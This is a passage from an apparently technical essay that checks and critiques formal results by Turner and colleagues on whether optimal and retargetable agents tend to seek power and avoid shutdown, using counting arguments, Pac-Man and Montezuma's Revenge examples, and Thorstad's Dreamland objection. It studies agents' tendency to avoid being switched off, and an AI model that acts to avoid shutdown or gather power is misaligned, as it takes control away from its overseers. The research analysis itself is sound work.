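But going to the Inn is optimal only if the Inn has the highest of the three rewards, which happens with probability ⅓. Otherwise East or West is best, and the agent gets there one step sooner by going straight to the Gate. Stopping at the Inn would replace one step at the best reward with one at a lower reward. So the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability ⅔.

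The same example rules out a claim about most distributions. Under every distribution, the Inn has at least as much POWER as the Gate at γ = 1, because the agent can reach everything from the Inn that it can reach from the Gate. But the uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, and under it the Gate is more likely to be optimal. "Tends to gain POWER" and "tends to be optimal" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own proof. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, repeats the example with the caption "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental", meaning that seeking power need not be useful for most goals.

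One claim can hold without the other because POWER depends on how much an extra option adds on average, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. The Inn raises the expected best reward from ⅔ to ¾, but two times in three another option is better.

The result also depends on the standard of optimality. The wasted step counts against the Inn only under the finer, Blackwell standard. Under the long-run average standard, going to the Inn is always among the best choices. Theorem 6.13 doesn't help to choose between the two routes, because it concerns where agents end up, not which actions take them there.

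Turner and colleagues identify a situation in which both claims hold. If two actions lead to separate sets of destinations, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to be average-optimal (Theorem 6.13) and tends to gain more POWER at γ = 1 (Proposition 6.12). This applies to the left and right rooms, but not to the Inn and the Gate, because both of those lead to East and West. Turner and colleagues think this situation is reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

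## Why do k times as many cycles win about k/(k+1) of the permutations?

A single swap guarantees the larger set B at least half of the untied reward functions in every orbit, and this bound stays at half however much larger B is. Turner and colleagues suspected that richer environments produce stronger tendencies. They ended their paper by asking whether an environment where Theorem 6.13 holds for a million involutions has a stronger guarantee than one where it holds for a single involution. Turner sketched an answer in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and Turner and Tadepalli published the proof. The guarantee does get stronger, but its strength depends on how many separate copies of A fit into B, and that number can be much smaller than the number of involutions.

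### Two swaps in the Pac-Man game

In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, the proof needed only the swap of the ghost with the cherry, but the ghost can also be swapped with the apple. The table lists the rewards in the order ghost, cherry, apple.

| Death is best | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

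Each of the orbit's six members appears here exactly once. Applying each of the two swaps to the two members where death wins gives four different members where survival wins, so survival wins in 4 of 6.

The four can't coincide, and the reason doesn't depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0. If death is strictly best, swapping the ghost with the cherry makes the cherry strictly best, and swapping the ghost with the apple makes the apple strictly best. The cherry and the apple can't both be strictly best under the same reward function, so the two swaps never give the same result. In every orbit of this game, survival is therefore strictly best for at least twice as many reward functions as death is.

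### The conditions for a factor of k

Definition 3.2 in Turner and Tadepalli adds a number to the earlier meaning of "most". B beats A by a factor of k if, in every orbit,

(members that strictly favour B) ≥ k × (members that strictly favour A).

They write n for the factor k, which doesn't have to be a whole number. When k = 1, the relation is ≥most from Turner and colleagues.

Definition 3.5 sets out when such a factor is available. For each orbit, we need k permutations φ₁, …, φₖ that meet three conditions:

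1. Each of them turns every win for A into a win for B.
2. Every reward function they produce from a win for A is one we are willing to consider.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same reward function from wins for A, even if they start from different wins.

The permutations can change from one orbit to the next, but within an orbit the same k have to work for every win.

Theorem 3.6 follows from these conditions by counting. Suppose A has w wins in some orbit. Applying φ₁ to them gives w different reward functions, because a permutation can be undone. Each of φ₂ through φₖ also gives w different reward functions. By the first two conditions, all of these are wins for B and are included in the count. By the third, the k groups don't overlap, so B has at least kw wins.

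The second condition matters when some reward functions are ruled out in advance. If we allow only those that give the apple 0, two of the six Pac-Man rows are left, (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0). Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns one into the other, but swapping the ghost with the apple turns either row into one that isn't allowed. Death and survival now win one row each.

Turner and Tadepalli give an artificial decision rule that shows why the third condition is needed. The rule takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3, assigned to the ghost, cherry and apple in some order. It picks death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival for the other three orders. Either of the two swaps turns every death into a survival, so the first condition holds for both. But both swaps send the three deaths to the same three survivals, so the result is still 3 to 3 even with two working permutations.

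### From a factor to a share

Let a be the number of members that strictly favour A, and b the number that strictly favour B. If b ≥ ka, then a ≤ b/k, and so

a + b ≤ b/k + b = b(k + 1)/k.

Dividing b by each side gives

b/(a + b) ≥ k/(k + 1),

as long as at least one member isn't tied. This is the share of untied members that B wins. (Lemma B.3 in the paper counts ties towards B, and the same fraction is then a lower bound on B's share of the whole orbit.)

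| k | Share that B is sure to win | Most that A can win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

The first few copies make the most difference. Going from one copy to three adds 25 percentage points, while going from nine to 999 adds fewer than ten.

### When two copies are separate

It would be tedious to check directly that k permutations never produce the same reward function. Turner and Tadepalli replace this with a condition on the environment, Definition A.7. B contains k copies of A if there are involutions φ₁, …, φₖ such that each φᵢ turns A into a part of B, called Bᵢ, and leaves every other copy Bⱼ as it was. (It may rearrange the options within Bⱼ, as long as the set as a whole stays the same.)

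To see why this is enough, suppose A strictly beats B under some reward function r, and apply φ₁. The first copy, B₁, now has the value A had. The second copy, B₂, keeps its old value, because φ₁ doesn't change it as a set. That value was less than A's, since all of B was worth less than A, so B₁ now strictly beats B₂. By the same argument, applying φ₂ to any reward function under which A wins gives one under which B₂ strictly beats B₁. Both can't hold under the same reward function, so the images under φ₁ and φ₂ are disjoint.

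This argument fails if two copies share a state that φ₁ moves. Suppose A is the cycle between states 1 and 2. States 3, 4 and 5 are in a row on the other side, and the agent has to move at every step, so it can alternate between 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. Each alternation is a copy of A, but both use state 4. A swap that moves A onto states 3 and 4 must move state 4's reward away, which also changes the alternation between 4 and 5.

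The factor of two is then lost. In the orbit that gives one of the five states a reward of 1 and the others 0, A is best when the 1 is in state 1 or 2, and B is best when it is in state 3, 4 or 5, so B wins by 3 to 2 rather than 4 to 2.

(Read literally, Definition A.7 allows a set to contain any number of copies of itself, through the permutation that moves nothing. Turner and Tadepalli point this out in a footnote and leave it in. It does no harm, because A can never strictly beat a set that includes A, so there are no wins to multiply.)

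Theorem D.11 applies this argument to average-optimal agents. It extends Theorem 6.13 from one copy to k copies and still requires that the remaining options share no states with A or B. Its proof has the same small gap as the proof of Theorem 6.13, in the step that restricts each involution to the states in A and B. Restricting each involution to the states in A and all k copies closes the gap.

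### Three-quarters in the eight-state example

Corollary D.12 is the version that applies to shutdown. If the agent can reach a group of m one-state cycles and at least k × m other one-state cycles, then the long-run distributions outside the group together have at least k times as many strict wins as the group does.

In the eight-state example, the group contains only Off. The agent could instead stay in L1, R1 or R2, so k = 3. Each of the three involutions exchanges Off with a different one of these states and leaves the other two fixed, so avoiding Off is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, up from the one-half that Turner and colleagues had proved.

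To see how close this comes to the true share, suppose the eight rewards are all different. For shutdown to win, Off must have a larger reward than L1, R1 and R2, which happens in exactly a quarter of the orbit. In some of these cases, alternating between L1 and L2 can still beat shutdown if L2's reward is large enough. But it can't if Off's reward is also larger than L2's, and Off has the largest reward of all five states in exactly a fifth of the orbit. So shutdown always wins in between a fifth and a quarter of the orbit.

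Both ends of this range occur. With the rewards 0, 128, 192, 224, 240, 248, 252 and 254, the average of any two is below every reward that lies between them. A large reward in L2 therefore never lets the left room beat Off when L1 holds less than Off, and shutdown wins 10,080 of the 40,320 members, exactly a quarter. With the rewards 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, any reward larger than Off's is at least twice as large, so the alternation beats Off whenever L2 holds more than Off. Shutdown then wins 8,064 members, exactly a fifth.

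So three-quarters is the best bound that holds for every orbit in this environment. The alternation on the left can favor staying on, but it is not a fourth copy of Off.

The same example shows why even a million involutions might not guarantee much. An involution that exchanges Off with R1 can pair up or fix the other six states in any of 76 ways. There are 76 more involutions that exchange Off with L1 and 76 that exchange it with R2, so 228 involutions turn staying in Off into staying somewhere else. If each one counted, staying on would have to win at least 228/229 of the untied cases, or 99.6%, but we have just seen that it never wins more than 80% when the rewards all differ. The 228 involutions produce only three different copies. Turner and Tadepalli's claim that more symmetries mean a stronger tendency is therefore right only if the additional symmetries produce additional copies.

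### One in a million

Turner and Tadepalli say that "it may be the case" that only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they don't derive this figure from a count. For Corollary D.12 to guarantee that figure when immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, the player would have to be able to reach 999,999 other one-state cycles, presumably other "game over" states.

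A number like that is plausible. If each of twenty pellets can be either eaten or left when the game ends, there are 1,048,576 possible boards, and a maze has many more than twenty pellets. But the player may not be able to reach every combination, so confirming the number would require counting the reachable ones.

The blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* extends the reasoning to the real world, where an agent can do trillions of things if it stays alive and very little if it dies, and concludes that nearly all members of an orbit will favour survival. This assumes that the trillions of things are copies of the few, in the strict sense above, and the post gives no argument for it. In 2023 Turner added a note at the top calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems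 do what people want). He argued that real agents don't follow optimal policies, and that a reward function is a tool for training an agent, not a description of its goals.

Turner also argues in the post that if 99.99% of the variants of a reward function make survival strictly optimal, then those variants favour avoiding death in every situation the agent might be in, not only at the start. This is true only as long as the agent can still reach something better than death. Suppose the agent can go from Start either to East, where it can stay forever, or to a hall that leads to West or Off. If East has reward 3, Off has 2 and West has 1, survival is strictly optimal at Start, but an agent in the hall does best by shutting down.

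### Where the bound is exact and where it is loose

For one-state cycles we can compare the guarantee with the true count. Suppose the agent's only options are to stay in one of m states that belong to A, or in one of n states that belong to B, and all rewards are different. Whichever state holds the highest of the m + n rewards is the best place to stay. Over the whole orbit, that reward is in each of the m + n states equally often. So B wins exactly

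n/(m + n)

of the orbit.

The guarantee depends on how many copies of A fit into B without overlapping. Each copy takes up m of the n states, so n/m copies fit, rounded down. When Turner and Tadepalli apply their result to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they also round down, after dividing the number of final screens that require leaving the first room by the number that don't.

| States in A | States in B | True share for B | Copies that fit | Guaranteed share |
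|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 62.5% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 199 | 66.6% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 51 | 96.23% | 25 | 96.15% |

If n is a multiple of m, the guarantee equals the true share. With three states against five, one copy uses three of the five, and the remaining two are too few for another, so the theorem guarantees no more than the single swap did.

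Rounding down to k understates the true share the most when B is just short of twice the size of A, as with 199 against 100. If only k copies fit, then n/m is below k + 1, so the true share is below (k + 1)/(k + 2). The error from using k/(k + 1) is therefore less than 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is a sixth for k = 1 and about a seventh of a percentage point for k = 25.

The last row of the table is from *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, where Turner uses two death states and 51 ways to end up alive to illustrate a conjecture that would remove the rounding. Turner and Tadepalli state it formally as Conjecture D.13. If A splits into m parts, B contains the same n copies of each part, and the involution for one part leaves the other parts of A unchanged, then B should win at least n/m times as often as A. For two states against three, the conjecture would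 give a factor of 3/2, while the theorem gives 1.

For one-state cycles and a single known reward function, the conjecture is easy to confirm. If the rewards are all different, the factor is exactly n/m, as above. Repeated rewards can only help B, provided that it is at least as large as A. Take three states against five, and suppose two of the eight states share the highest reward. There are 28 ways to place that pair. Both are in B in 10 of them, both are in A in 3, and in the other 15 each side has one and the result is a tie. B wins 10 of the 13 untied placements, or 77%, which is more than 62.5%. In general, if t states share the highest reward, B's wins and A's wins are in the ratio

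n(n − 1)…(n − t + 1) to m(m − 1)…(m − t + 1),

and each factor after the first favours B at least as strongly as n/m does. (If t is larger than m, A has no wins at all.) What the conjecture adds is the same result for more complicated options, such as longer cycles and random outcomes, and for uncertain reward functions.

### Cycles that aren't copies

The shorthand "twice as many options, twice as many reward functions" is false for cycles in general. Turner and Tadepalli paraphrase their result this way, with 500 times as many options instead of twice as many.

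Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter one of two loops. Each loop has two states that the agent alternates between, and the loops share no states. Five states matter (Off and two in each loop), and there are three long-run distributions, one of which is shutdown. Staying on has a two-to-one advantage if we count cycles.

Another orbit consists of the reward functions that give three of the five states a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. It has ten members.

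| Off | The other 1s | Members | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in each loop | 4 | Shutdown |
| 1 | Both in the same loop | 2 | Tie |
| 0 | Two in one loop, one in the other | 4 | Staying on |

The result is 4 to 4 with two ties. As in the Day and Night example, neither loop is a copy of staying in Off, so the number of copies is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing here.

In other orbits, such as the one with rewards 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, shutdown wins more permutations than the loops do. As with the list that ended in 254, the average of two of these rewards is always less than any reward between them. A loop can therefore beat Off only if both of its states have higher rewards than Off. The orbit has 120 members, 24 for each reward that Off can have.

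| Reward in Off | Wins for shutdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24 | No state holds more |
| 14 | 24 | Only one state holds more |
| 12 | 16 | Shutdown loses if 14 and 15 are in the same loop |
| 8 | 0 | Three states hold more, so two of them share a loop |
| 0 | 0 | Every state holds more |

Shutdown wins 64 to 56, although there are two ways to stay on and only one way to shut down.

If shutting down were also a loop of two states, for example because a machine that is off alternates between two idle states, the two other loops would count as copies of it because they have the same number of states. Staying on would then have at least twice as many wins as shutting down in every orbit.

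Adding loops lets staying on win more of the orbit, but adding one-state cycles would help much more. The table extends the last example to more loops, with rewards spaced in the same way, closer together towards the top. With N loops, shutdown's share of such an orbit is 4ᴺ / ((2N + 1) · C(2N, N)), where C(2N, N) is the number of ways to choose N things from 2N.

| Ways to stay on | Shutdown's share if they are two-state loops | Shutdown's share if they are one-state cycles |
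|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 25% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 1% |

For one-state cycles, shutdown's share is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cycles, so having ten times as many cuts the share to about a tenth of its previous value. For the loops, the share is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so the same reduction requires about a hundred times as many loops.

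## Does the argument need an agent that chooses optimally?

The swapping proof compares the best option in A with the best option in B, but it only requires that when we move the rewards, the agent's choice moves with them, so the agent doesn't have to choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli use this to show that agents that choose at random, settle for "good enough" or even aim for the worst outcome also tend towards the larger set.

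### What the swap needs from a decision rule

A decision rule takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives each set of outcomes X a probability p(X, θ) that the agent ends up in it. Under Definition 3.3, the rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ works for every θ:

if p(A, θ) > p(B, θ), then p(B, φθ) > p(A, φθ).

The counting step from the swapping proof doesn't require the agent to choose optimally, and it then gives Proposition 3.4, that B wins at least as many members of every orbit as A does.

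The parameter doesn't have to be a reward function. In one example, the rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death for 1 and survival for the other five. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from death to survival.

Definition 3.3 takes for granted what the original proof had to establish, that one swap reverses every win for A. So we still have to check this for each rule. Two properties are enough if B contains a copy of A:

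- If we relabel the outcomes and move the rewards in the same way, the probabilities move with them, so p(φX, φθ) = p(X, θ).
- Adding outcomes to a set never makes it less likely, which is true of any probability.

Boltzmann choice has both properties. It picks each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's utility (its reward, in the examples here) and T is the temperature. At a higher T, differences in utility affect the choice less.

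Suppose the ghost in the simplified Pac-Man game is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and T = 5. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, so the agent picks death (the ghost) with probability 66.5%, the cherry with 24.5% and the apple with 9.0%. Let A be death, B the two fruits, and φ the permutation that swaps the ghost with the cherry.

| Step | Reason | Here |
|---|---|---|
| p(A, φu) ≤ p(φB, φu) | A is part of φB | 24.5% ≤ 33.5% |
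| p(φB, φu) = p(B, u) | Options and utilities moved together | 33.5% = 33.5% |
| p(B, u) < p(A, u) | Death is more likely under u | 33.5% < 66.5% |
| p(A, u) = p(φA, φu) | Options and utilities moved together | 66.5% = 66.5% |
| p(φA, φu) ≤ p(B, φu) | φA is part of B | 66.5% ≤ 75.5% |

These are the same five steps as in the proof for optimal agents, with a probability in place of the best average reward.

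### Five ways to choose between death and two fruits

The orbit of these utilities has six members, and the ghost has each of the three values in two of them. The table shows the agent's chance of dying for each of the ghost's values, the number of members in which death is more likely, and the number in which survival is more likely.

| Rule | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 | Death | Survival | Tied |
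|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimise utility | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The count is the same for a minimiser as for a maximiser, because minimising a list of utilities means maximising its negative, and the theorem also covers negative utilities.

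At the temperature of 1 that Turner and Tadepalli use, Boltzmann choice is almost the same as maximising, and an agent whose reward for the ghost is 10 dies 99.3% of the time. Above a temperature of about 10.4, even this agent dies less than half the time, so all six reward functions in the orbit make survival more likely than death.

A satisficer picks at random among the options whose utility is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 3, the options worth 10 and 5 both qualify. If the ghost is one of them, the agent dies half the time, which is a tie. If the ghost has 0, the agent always survives. (The caption of Turner and Tadepalli's own table claims that two-thirds of the orbit strictly favours survival under each rule it covers. For the satisficer the figure is one-third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because no member favours death.)

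The satisficer's count depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Death more likely | Survival more likely | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At 0 every option qualifies, so the agent chooses at random. At 7 only the best option qualifies, so the agent maximises. At 11 nothing qualifies, and the definition gives both sets a probability of 0.

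The chances of dying in each row of the table of five rules add up to 100%, so the agent's average chance of dying over the orbit is one in three under every rule. The average is the same because there are three endings and the rules ignore which is which. The rules differ only in how the chance of dying varies across the orbit. The maximiser dies for certain in two members and never in the other four, while the random chooser has a one-in-three chance of dying in each of the six.

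### How far the result extends

Theorem A.13 covers every rule that chooses using only the expected utilities of the available options. One such rule is to draw several options at random and take the best. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of the options, is also covered if all options start out equally likely.

The result can fail if the starting probabilities are unequal. Suppose they are 80% for the ghost and 10% for each fruit, and the "top fraction" includes every option. The agent then dies 80% of the time, whatever the utilities are. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result holds if no option in B starts out less likely than any option in A.

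The theorem also requires each swap to turn the full set of available options into itself. This condition is stricter than the one in the theorem for average-optimal agents, and the eight-state example doesn't meet it. Swapping Off with R1 turns the alternation between R1 and R2 into an alternation between Off and R2, which the agent can't do. Failing the condition doesn't matter for a maximiser, because extra options in B can't lower the best value available in B.

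The argument can fail for other rules, even ones that use only expected utilities. Suppose the agent can stay in Off, R1 or R2, or alternate between R1 and R2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 5 in some order. Consider a rule that finds the option worth exactly the mean of two others, sets those three aside and picks the one that is left. If Off, R1 and R2 have rewards 1, 0 and 5, for example, alternating is worth 2.5, the mean of R1 and R2, so the rule sets those three aside and picks Off. It picks Off in all six members of the orbit, though nobody would build such an agent.

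### Rules that escape

The simplest rule that the argument doesn't cover always picks death. Permuting its parameter never changes its choice, so it picks death for every parameter in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli call this rule "stubborn".

An agent that chooses at random also ignores its parameter, but it counts as retargetable. No parameter makes death more likely than survival, so there are no cases to reverse. The name is misleading here, because changing the agent's rewards doesn't change its behavior.

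A rule can also pick death under every permutation of the utilities, but only when they are close together. Suppose an agent adds 20 to the ghost's utility and then maximises. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it picks death in all six permutations. With 100, 5 and 0, it picks death only when the ghost has the 100, so it picks survival in four of the six. This rule isn't retargetable either, because the swap has to work for every parameter.

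### The first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They begin with the first move, when the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let A be going down and B the other four moves.

If the agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward, we can swap the reward for going down with the reward for any of the other four moves. This gives a factor of four, so B wins at least four-fifths of the untied cases in every orbit.

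They then consider an agent that has to learn the rewards. It makes 100 trial moves, estimating each move's reward as it goes, and then settles on the move with the highest estimate. On each trial it explores with probability ε and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate so far. They bound the chance that it never tries the best move by (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 8% for ε = 0.1. So the agent usually learns to maximise, and they conclude that the same factor of four applies to it.

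The proof is meant to hold for any starting estimates, but it does so only if the agent explores enough. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, the estimate for going down starts at 0, the other four start at −100, and ε is 0.001. The agent then has a 90% chance of never exploring, in which case it ends up going down whatever the rewards are. If all five estimates start equal and the agent breaks ties at random, the factor of four holds for any ε, because the algorithm treats all five moves alike.

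These results cover which move the agent makes, but little of what happens next. Suppose the agent dies unless its first move is down. If we permute the rewards of moves, most reward functions lead it to choose a different move and die. If we permute the rewards of outcomes, most lead it to survive, so it goes down. Both counts are correct, but they cover different sets of reward functions.

### Leaving the first room

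Turner and Tadepalli therefore assign a separate reward to each screen the game could show after 1,000 steps. They argue that far more of these screens require leaving the first room than don't, since the score, the items and the surroundings can all vary, but they don't count them. For an agent that picks a final screen with the highest reward, they prove that the reward functions that make it leave outnumber those that make it stay by at least the ratio of screens that require leaving to screens that don't, rounded down.

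An agent could leave the room, come back and finish on a screen that doesn't reveal that it left. The result still holds, because counting only the revealing screens misses these cases and so understates how often the agent leaves.

Random choice also favours leaving if the agent picks a final screen at random and then carries out a plan that reaches it. This differs from pressing buttons at random, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to turning a steering wheel at random rather than driving to a random destination.

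A more realistic reward function gives each type of item a value and adds up the values of the items the agent holds at the end, which leaves only four numbers to permute. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet instead. Swapping the key's value with each other item's value gives a factor of three in favor of leaving (Proposition C.9).

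For a perfect maximiser, this understates the advantage of leaving. Turner and Tadepalli also note that an agent that leaves can finish with both a key and a sword. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, staying earns at most 5, while leaving can earn 7. If all items have positive values, a perfect maximiser never stays, so no swap is necessary.

### What happens when an algorithm has to learn

A training process takes a reward function and produces a policy that depends partly on chance. Turner and Tadepalli treat this process as a decision rule, where p(A, θ) is the probability that training with θ gives a policy that ends up in A. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policies it produces.

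The argument concerns an algorithm that can explore the three rooms to the right of the first. According to the argument, if training produces a policy that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have fetched the sword. Swapping the two values then makes the agent leave. But this assumes that the algorithm learns to fetch the sword whenever the sword is worth more than the key, which the argument doesn't show for any particular algorithm.

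DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, is at the other extreme. Turner and Tadepalli infer from its published score of zero that it never reaches even the first key. Changing the value of items it never finds can't affect what it learns, so its policies stay in the first room for every set of item values, much like the stubborn rule.

They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, to be highly retargetable, and speculate that more impressive algorithms generally are. For example, if only the starting state has a reward, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. If the reward is instead at the end of the game, only a very good algorithm learns to reach it.

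This makes it plausible that an algorithm must be capable before its behaviour can follow the reward to distant outcomes. But it doesn't show that capability is enough, because a capable algorithm could still have a strong bias towards some outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove their results for explicit decision rules and for the simple learner that tries out first moves. Their claims about DQN and Go-Explore are informal, and they report no training runs of their own.

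They also suggest a way to extend the proofs to algorithms that stop early. If a decision rule approaches a limit as an algorithm runs for longer, and the limit favours B in the orbit sense, they expect the rule to favour B after some finite time, "under rather mild conditions". Those conditions must account for ties. Suppose the limit gives death and survival a probability of ½ each for every parameter, while after t steps death has a probability of ½ + 1/t. The limit meets the definition of ≥most because the two probabilities are equal, but at every finite t greater than 2, death is more likely for every parameter.

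### When some reward functions are ruled out

Simple retargetability assumes that every permutation of an allowed parameter is also allowed. But a designer would never consider some reward functions, so Turner and Tadepalli count only the "orbit inside Θ", the members of the orbit that belong to the set Θ of allowed parameters. As with the factor of k, the permutations must send every parameter in Θ for which A wins to a parameter that is also in Θ.

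How much this matters depends on what is ruled out. The table shows the effect on an optimal agent in the Pac-Man game, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

| Allowed utilities | Members left | Death best | Survival best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Cherry worth more than apple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ghost never worth the least | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ghost always worth the most | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, survival still has twice as many wins as death, but one of the original swaps no longer works. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the only win for death is (10, 5, 0). Swapping the ghost with the apple gives (0, 5, 10), which isn't allowed, but a rotation gives (0, 10, 5), which is. The definition of a factor of k permits any permutation, including rotations, so the factor of two still holds.

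In the last row, every reward function that favours survival is outside Θ, so no permutation can turn a reward function in Θ into one that favours survival and is still in Θ. The result therefore does not cover a designer who always gives shutdown the highest reward.

Even a single reward function can cause trouble. If every item in *Montezuma's Revenge* is worth 0, permuting the values changes nothing, so this reward function is alone in its orbit. An algorithm that stays in the first room when it gets no reward then favours staying in the whole of that orbit. Turner and Tadepalli leave out the all-zero case for this reason when they discuss learning algorithms. (They state Proposition C.9 for any four item values, but their proof covers only positive ones.)

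Reward functions based on items are a restricted set. Two screens that show the same items must have the same reward, so swapping the rewards of two individual screens usually gives a function that no set of item values could produce. Permuting the four item values instead always gives another reward function based on items.

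## Does the count depend on how states and rewards are described?

Suppose Start leads to Off and to three rooms, and the agent stays forever wherever it goes. If all the rewards are different, staying on is optimal for three-quarters of each orbit, as in the earlier count of one state against three. Now suppose the agent is a robot that can power down with its arm in any of nine positions, and we list each position as a separate state. The robot then has twelve states it can stay in, and it is off in nine of them. The highest reward is in one of those nine for 9 out of every 12 permutations, so shutting down is now optimal for three-quarters of each orbit. The result reversed because we listed the states differently, even though the robot can do exactly what it could do before.

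### Splitting one state into many

With d ways of being off and three rooms, shutdown is optimal for d/(d + 3) of the permutations, which is half when d = 3 and 99% when d = 297. This share changes only when one side is split more finely than the other. If we record nine arm positions for each room as well as for shutdown, there are 27 ways to stay on and 9 ways to be off, so shutdown's share returns to a quarter.

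Uneven detail can easily get into a sensible model. Suppose a robot looks after ten lamps, which it can set in 1,024 patterns, and it can switch itself off at any time. A model with a single Off state has 1,025 places to stay, so with distinct rewards shutdown is best in 1 case out of 1,025. But the lamps are still there after the robot is off. If the model keeps track of them, there are 1,024 ways to be on and 1,024 ways to be off, and shutdown is best half the time. (Switching off immediately is still a poor choice for nearly all of these reward functions, because it leaves the lamps in their present pattern, one outcome out of 2,048.)

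The agent must also be able to choose among the new states. If the robot's arm comes to rest in a random position, shutting down is worth the average of nine rewards, and neither side has a guaranteed majority, as in the Day and Night example.

### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on the state list. His Dreamland Problem replaces Off in the eight-state example with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, and each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorems then imply that agents tend to prefer Dreamland to either room, in the same sense that they tend to avoid Off.

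Three states are enough, provided that the agent can also stay in each of them. One corresponds to R-entry and the other two to R1 and R2, and the same three can stand in for the left room. The paths match step by step, so Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate. The result in favour of Dreamland is in this respect stronger than the result against Off, Corollary 6.14, which covers only long-run average reward.

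Those comparisons cover one room at a time, and Dreamland needs more states to outweigh both rooms together. Four Dreamland states can match L1, L2, R1 and R2, so twelve contain three separate copies of everything the agent can do forever in the two rooms. With twelve, entering Dreamland is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of the untied members of every orbit, the same guarantee that avoiding Off had in the original example.

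Thorstad considers two responses and finds a problem with each. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then we could easily fix the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland, since they would tend to go there and stay. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he argues that it gives up the style of counting used to conclude that agents avoid shutdown. If an agent treats a large network of sheep-counting states much as it would treat a single Off state, we can't conclude much from the fact that Off is a single state.

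The first response is hard to believe, because an agent rewarded for collecting apples has no reason to enter a place without apples, however many states that place contains. The second may damage the counting argument less than Thorstad suggests. If all Dreamland states must have the same reward, Dreamland is worth the same as a single Off state with that reward, and three-quarters of reward functions again favor avoiding shutdown. But the rule that similar states get the same reward must then apply outside Dreamland too. R1 and R2 count as two options only if the agent might value them differently, and we can't tell from the model whether it might.

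### Does the agent's design settle the list?

The strongest reply is that the list should follow real differences in what the agent can bring about, so nobody is free to choose it. Turner makes a version of this reply in a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*. He considers the objection that one state in a diagram might really be a million states that only look alike to us, in which case optimal policies would tend to go there. He writes that he used to think this made the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but that he was wrong, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model. Anyone who proposes a million states instead of one is therefore disagreeing about facts, either about what can happen in the task or about how detailed an encoding of its situation the agent will receive.

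On this view, Dreamland is a different environment from one with an off switch, so its different count isn't surprising. The reply works well for a program that plays Pac-Man, where the code fixes what a state is. It rules out adding a million states just to get a different answer.

For other agents, the argument must also assume that the encoding covers what happens after shutdown. In the lamp example, if states are the robot's sensor readings, there is only one Off state, because the sensors give no readings when the robot is off. Shutdown is then best for 1 in 1,025 permutations. If states are arrangements of the room, there are 1,024 Off states, and shutdown is best for half of the permutations. Both encodings reflect real differences, so to choose between them we have to know whether the robot's goals can concern the lamps once it is off.

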